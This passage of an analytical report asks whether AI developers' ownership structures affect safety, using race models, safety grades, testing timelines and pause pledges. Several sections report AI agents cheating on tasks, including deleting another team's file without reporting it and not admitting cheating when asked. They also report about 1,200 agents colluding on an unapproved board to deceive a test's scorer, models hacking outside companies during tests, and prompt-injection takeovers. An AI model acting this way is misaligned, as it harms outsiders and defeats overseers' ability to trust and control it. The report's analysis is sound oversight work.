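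In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic gives others a reason to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate. It is hard to measure which effect is larger. Recruits can report which practices they liked, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved without Anthropic.

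### Why a mission can also make agreement easier

People who care about the world also have more to lose from a disaster. Suppose two developers each choose a careful or a fast plan. If they choose the same plan, each earns $50bn. If only one chooses the fast plan, it earns $80bn and the other earns $20bn. The chance of a disaster is zero if both are careful, 20% if one is fast and 30% if both are fast.

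The table shows how three leaders would value the results. For the second, a disaster would be as bad as losing $200bn. For the third, a disaster would be equally bad, and a rival's victory would be as bad as losing $40bn. If both developers choose the same plan, each has an even chance of winning.

| Value to the leader ($bn) | Both careful | Only this developer fast | Only the rival fast | Both fast |
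|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the company's earnings | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Also fears a disaster | 50 | 40 | −20 | −10 |
| Also fears a rival's victory | 30 | 40 | −60 | −30 |

The leader who cares only about earnings always chooses the fast plan. The one who also fears a disaster makes the same choice as the rival, whether careful or fast. Two such leaders could keep an agreement without any penalty for breaking it, as long as each could check what the other was doing. Once they also fear each other's victory, both return to the fast plan, even though they would much prefer both to be careful. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the whole industry to one.

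Fear of disaster may do little to restrain a leader who expects a rival to go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when everyone would suffer a catastrophe, players may race no matter how large it is. In the example, if one fast developer created the same 30% risk as two, a leader facing a fast rival could not reduce the risk by being careful. The risk would be the same either way, so the only difference would be the extra $30bn from racing.

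So a shared mission helps most when leaders believe that their own restraint will change what others do. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and Altman told reporters that slowing down was in everyone's interest, according to Axios. This suggests some belief that restraint can influence others, but signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

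Competition law is another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the threat of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating even when it would clearly make AI safer. Lawfare explains that a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because antitrust cases of this kind depend on an agreement between companies. US law therefore makes it easiest for developers to slow down alone, which is the option they are least willing to try.

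### Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures. Live in the Future reports that a new version in February 2026 replaced this commitment with non-binding public goals, on the reasoning that a company that pauses alone lets less careful competitors take the lead.

Anthropic repeated the argument in June, when it called for the world to keep open the option of a pause. It said that one company stopping would mainly change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). A useful pause would need several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic also warned that poorly coordinated slowdowns could reduce safety overall (The Irish Times, 2026).

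Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will unilaterally give outside evaluators access but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that stricter rules in the West could let competitors elsewhere move faster.

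A prospectus is meant to warn investors about what might hurt them, so it naturally stresses competition. But Anthropic had made the same case before it had public shareholders. In reply to the charge that the company never gives anything up, Amodei writes that it has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

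Whether Anthropic is right about slowing alone depends on how many rivals are close behind. In the two-team race, if A publicly commits to complete precautions whatever B does, B no longer has to skip as many precautions to get ahead. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of a disaster falls from 60% to about 20%.

If Team C joins with a capability of 0.45, then once A drops out of contention, B and C race with only 0.05 between them. The winner's safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster rises to 90%. This second case looks closer to Anthropic's situation, since OpenAI, Google and others are all competing. It doesn't rule out shorter or narrower steps, though. After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, OpenAI paused its own training without waiting for anyone else to agree.

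The argument that others will create the danger anyway can also justify almost any release, and Anthropic's policy has a check on this. Rohan Sharma explains that the chief executive and another officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks its competitors already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The trustees own no shares, so money should not sway them. But if they share the founders' view of Anthropic's rivals, they may find the argument as persuasive as the founders do.

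## Predictions for each structure and what developers have done

The theory makes different predictions for a capped-profit company, a public benefit corporation under a foundation or trust, and a conventional company under a founder. Each prediction depends on conditions that may not hold.

| Structure | Prediction when safety costs time | When the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capped profit | Almost no extra caution while the company is worth far less than its cap. Near the cap, investors gain little from speed and prefer to test. | Investors renegotiate the cap before it binds, or the party that gets the excess also controls releases. |
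| Public benefit corporation under a foundation or trust | More willing to delay a model to protect outsiders, even if the delay lowers the company's value. | The guardians learn of a release too late, fear a less careful rival, or can't keep the staff. A foundation with shares may want speed itself. |
| Conventional company under a founder | Avoids accidents that could ruin the company, but takes profitable risks with other people's safety. | The founder cares about outsiders, or is rich enough elsewhere to bear the company's ruin. Regulators or customers punish unsafe products quickly. |

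OpenAI capped its investors' returns until October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation. Anthropic has a trust, and founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

Companies with any of the five structures have a reason to test, because an accident could ruin them. Their behaviour should differ only when caution protects outsiders at the company's expense, so the most useful evidence would be decisions in which a developer knowingly gave up money for other people's safety. Few such decisions are public, and most of the available evidence is less direct.

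### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Scores range from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

| Developer | Structure | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit, trust | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit, foundation | C+ | C | 2.28 |
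| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Conventional | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Conventional | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Conventional | D | F | 0.65 |

The two public benefit corporations came first and second, as the theory predicts. But the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the highest-graded conventional company, is much smaller than the gap between Google DeepMind and xAI, another conventional company. Meta's grade rose and xAI's fell while both were conventional companies, so something other than legal form changed their grades.

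The index is also partly circular. One indicator is the company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic and OpenAI may earn marks simply for having unusual legal forms. This doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the order is the same without the governance grade. The letter grades for the other five subjects average 2.46 for Anthropic, 2.12 for OpenAI, 2.00 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.54 for xAI.

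A more serious problem is that many indicators reward openness. A developer can gain marks by publishing a safety policy or answering the institute's survey without delaying a model. xAI did not answer the survey, which may partly explain its low grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

The reviewers' advice gives more information than the grades about who controls releases. They told OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the internal group that assesses risks. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI, a public benefit corporation, and Google DeepMind, part of a conventional company, therefore had much the same weakness, at least below the level of OpenAI's foundation.

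### How often AI agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of each scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

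| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Alphabet | Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Alphabet | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. However, Alphabet's models cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8% under the same ownership, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than the Gemini 4 model that cheated least. The differences among the lowest-cheating models are also uncertain, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

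The ranking depends on the test. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded least often against two Gemini 4 models, at 2.3% and 2.5%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

Gray Swan is connected to the winner through its co-founder Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers. The connection doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to want another organisation to repeat the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported on a different test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked.

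Even a perfect test of this kind would measure models better than it measures a developer's willingness to take risks. Suppose a developer finds that its new agent cheats in 20% of runs, holds it back for three months and releases it once the rate falls to 8%. A rival releases its own agent without checking, and that agent happens to cheat in only 2% of runs. The rival gets the better score, although it took the bigger risk and did not delay its release.

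Customers also dislike agents that delete their files, so a profit-seeking company, whoever owns it, has good reason to fix obvious faults such as cheating on everyday work. A low rate of cheating may reflect skill at training or just a newer model. It is weak evidence of what the developer would do about a danger that customers couldn't see.

### Testing time at OpenAI

Thrift researchers learned more by studying the same institution before and after it changed ownership form than by comparing different institutions. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 allows a similar comparison. The time outsiders get to test a model before its release is a more direct measure of how the developer makes release decisions.

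Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them from developers' and testers' reports and checked some by hand. The figure for GPT-4 comes from testers quoted by TechBriefly (2025). METR and SecureBio are research organisations that test AI models.

| Model and release date | Tester | Time for testing |
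|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several outside experts | About six months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| *OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025* | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing time fell by far the most before the restructuring, when OpenAI still had its profit cap and the nonprofit was already in charge. In April 2025, eight staff members and outside testers said they were getting days for work that would normally take months. Testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months, so a week of testing could easily have missed them. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought more caution was needed.

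This fits the prediction for a company far below its cap, but it doesn't show that removing the cap made OpenAI hastier. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 got less testing time than GPT-5 but about as much as the models before GPT-5. The testers also differed, and an update to an existing model may need less testing than a new one.

Anthropic was a private public benefit corporation throughout, so it can serve as a comparison, as the mutuals did for the thrifts that converted. The UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

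Anthropic, the developer with the highest safety grade, gave outside testers no more time than OpenAI did. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks. Among the recent models in this record, only GPT-5 came close; METR got access four weeks before release. These periods exclude developers' own testing, which could be much longer, and the record covers only releases with a published duration.

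### Commitments to stop

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped pledges to pause work on dangerous models unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that this happened before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything lasting.

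Two of the four are public benefit corporations and two belong to conventional companies, which suggests a shared cause, most likely competition. Anthropic's case fits the theory especially poorly. It dropped its pledge in February 2026, the same month that, according to Zinner, its trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. The trustees' new power either came too late to protect the pledge or made no difference.

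OpenAI's actions in August 2026 suggest the opposite. It slowed its own work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming model Astra did unexpectedly well at hacking. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

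OpenAI later concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while staff strengthened its safeguards. By September 10, OpenAI was selling banks a version of ChatGPT that ran on Astra.

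This is the best public example of a developer giving up time for safety, and it came after OpenAI had removed its cap. Several weeks is still short compared with the six months that GPT-4's testers had. A purely selfish company might also have paused, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away. OpenAI may also have been reacting to its recent accident, much as coal mines became safer after a disaster at a neighbouring mine.

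Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. It said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that was right, Anthropic had less reason to pause; otherwise, it was the less cautious of the two developers that month, despite having the more independent guardians.

The US government also affected when models were released in 2026, which makes the companies harder to compare. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI limited one launch to about 20 organisations at the government's request, and that the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models. A June order asked developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had already been giving the government early access, and Meta was the only holdout, according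 to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The conventional companies differed from one another here too.

### Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, too recently for a before-and-after comparison. In the thrift conversions that Schrand and Unal studied, credit risk began to rise only about three quarters after the change. At the same pace, any rise in risk at Anthropic would not begin until about August 2027.

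The listing could increase or reduce risk-taking. Public shareholders may press for quick results, as they seem to have done at the coal mines. But Anthropic expects to keep about $117bn from its share sales, and Zinner reports that about $70.7bn of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30. The new money alone would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate, so Anthropic can now better afford to hold back a model.

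If Anthropic's testing periods change over the next year or two, a fair comparison would need to allow for this money and start well before the listing, because a company that plans to sell shares may change its behaviour in advance. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause nine months before its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the plan to list influenced that decision.

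### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing in June 2026 but did not go ahead that year. Sam Altman said in September that, given what was happening with safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said OpenAI still had to work out what safety and alignment would require, and how the industry and governments could cooperate.

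If that was the real reason, OpenAI made a notable sacrifice by not listing. It could have raised a great deal of money, as Anthropic's sale soon showed, and its staff could have sold their shares more easily.

The timing fits other explanations better, though. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the 2027 date first surfaced in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Reports at the time said Altman was holding out for a $1tn valuation. Before that, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff the company would list in 2027 or sooner. So OpenAI kept roughly the same date while the explanation changed from readiness to price and then to safety.

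OpenAI also had enough private funding to wait. Investors had valued it at $852bn as a private company by the time of the Musk trial in the spring, and Altman said he felt no pressure to go public. A company with plenty of private money gives up less by staying private, so the postponement is weaker evidence of restraint.

The explanations overlap, because a break-in by a company's own agents is both a safety problem and bad news for its share price. Stan accepts that the safety explanation may be true. But safety worries most likely gave OpenAI a further reason for a delay it had already planned. The postponement also did not slow its products. OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for banks the day before Altman gave the interview.

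### Departures and dismissals of safety staff

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In an Associated Press report that included both sides' accounts, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

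The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including the weaknesses of unreleased models, and a researcher can break a real rule while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, outsiders would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules said and how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Punishing the three more harshly because their disclosures were embarrassing would weaken one of the few checks on OpenAI's release decisions, but the case would matter much less if the company treated everyone alike.

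The timing of the dismissals, a year after the restructuring, is poor evidence that the restructuring caused them. OpenAI had already lost senior safety researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, while it still had a profit cap. Anthropic also lost people, including Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry over safety concerns.

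Departure counts are also easy to misread. Anthropic's listing made it less financially risky for staff to leave, so a rise in protest resignations after November could mean that the company had become less careful, or only that staff were freer to object. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare safety staff with other employees who held similar amounts of stock.

### Break-ins during tests

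The incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with any simple link between legal form and safety. Faisal reports that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the scoring system of a cybersecurity test. Some later attacked Hugging Face.

Other developers had similar accidents. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic separately disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during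 a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The two public benefit corporations and two of the three conventional companies therefore made the same basic mistake of testing a model that was good at hacking without properly isolating it. Better isolation would have taken some time and money, and the people at risk were outsiders. The theory predicts that a founder-controlled conventional company would skimp on such a precaution, but that a developer with independent guardians would be less likely to.

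The guardians may not have known. A foundation or trust can choose directors and may be able to stop a launch, but it doesn't check how engineers set up a test. A right to block releases also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes before anyone proposes to release it.

The number of incidents is also a bad way to rank the companies. A developer that runs more tests has more chances of an accident, and one that searches its records carefully will find more of its accidents. Anthropic's four disclosures could reflect worse containment than Meta's or a more thorough search, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many tests each company ran and how it looked for problems.

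### Proposals to limit the whole industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed limits for all developers. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that would change over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

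Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published his company's figures on this measure four days later and offered to work with OpenAI. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would push developers to improve their models through kinds of training that the limit would not capture.

These proposals fit the idea that a public-benefit purpose makes developers more willing to slow down. The race model would also predict them from any developer that wants to avoid disaster, because each company gives up much less under a shared limit than by stopping alone. The limits would bind the most capable models first, so they aren't an obvious way for the leaders to hold back their rivals. Neither company has agreed to obey such a limit before the others do.

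Conventional companies have made similar gestures. Axios reported that all the leading developers had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute also found that the calls for a pause left out what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide.

### What five companies can show

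Balla and colleagues compared 1,160 thrifts, but this report compares only five companies, two of which are public benefit corporations. If legal form had no effect and every ranking of the five were equally likely, those two would take the top two places one time in ten. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20, and no ranking of these five could meet that standard.

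The safety index covers four more companies, three Chinese and one French. If all nine were ranked at random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places only one time in 36. But the extra companies also differ in the laws they face, their funding and how much they publish in English, and any of these differences could explain a low grade.

Seven low cheating rates from OpenAI and Anthropic are not seven independent pieces of evidence about ownership, because each company's models share methods, staff and data. Testing more models would not fix this, and it would not remove the selection problem either. The founders of both companies chose unusual legal forms partly because they worried about AI, and they might have run ordinary companies just as carefully.

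### Disclosures that would allow a better test

Researchers could learn more by studying individual releases. Gray Swan alone has published reports on 78 models, and each release involved a decision about when to stop testing. If developers disclosed the following facts for every major model, researchers could see what each decision cost:

- the planned release date, the actual date and the reason for any change
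- when each internal and outside tester got access, and when testing ended
- what the safety staff recommended, who made the final decision and whether that person overruled them
- every serious incident under a common definition, with the number of tests the company had run
- when leaders and staff could sell shares, and how much they sold

Researchers could use these facts to check whether a developer tests models for less time before a share sale. Because this compares releases from the same company, differences in founders and culture matter less. If testing times typically vary by about a week between releases, about 16 releases before share sales and 16 at other times would give a good chance of detecting a one-week difference. A large developer might release that many models within a few years.

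The same records would help less with studying legal form, which rarely changes, but they would give researchers a proper baseline for future conversions. If OpenAI lists its shares, researchers could compare it before and after the listing with developers whose structure did not change, as Sharma and Banerjee compared stock thrifts with mutuals when the government stopped its rescues.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, partly in a secure room on site. The plan also covers conversations with employees, disputes over the work and when the assessors may publish. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restricted than the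 "employee level" that Altman had promised. To help show how ownership affects risk-taking, the assessors would also need to see how OpenAI sets release dates, including cases where its safety staff asked for more time and did not get it.
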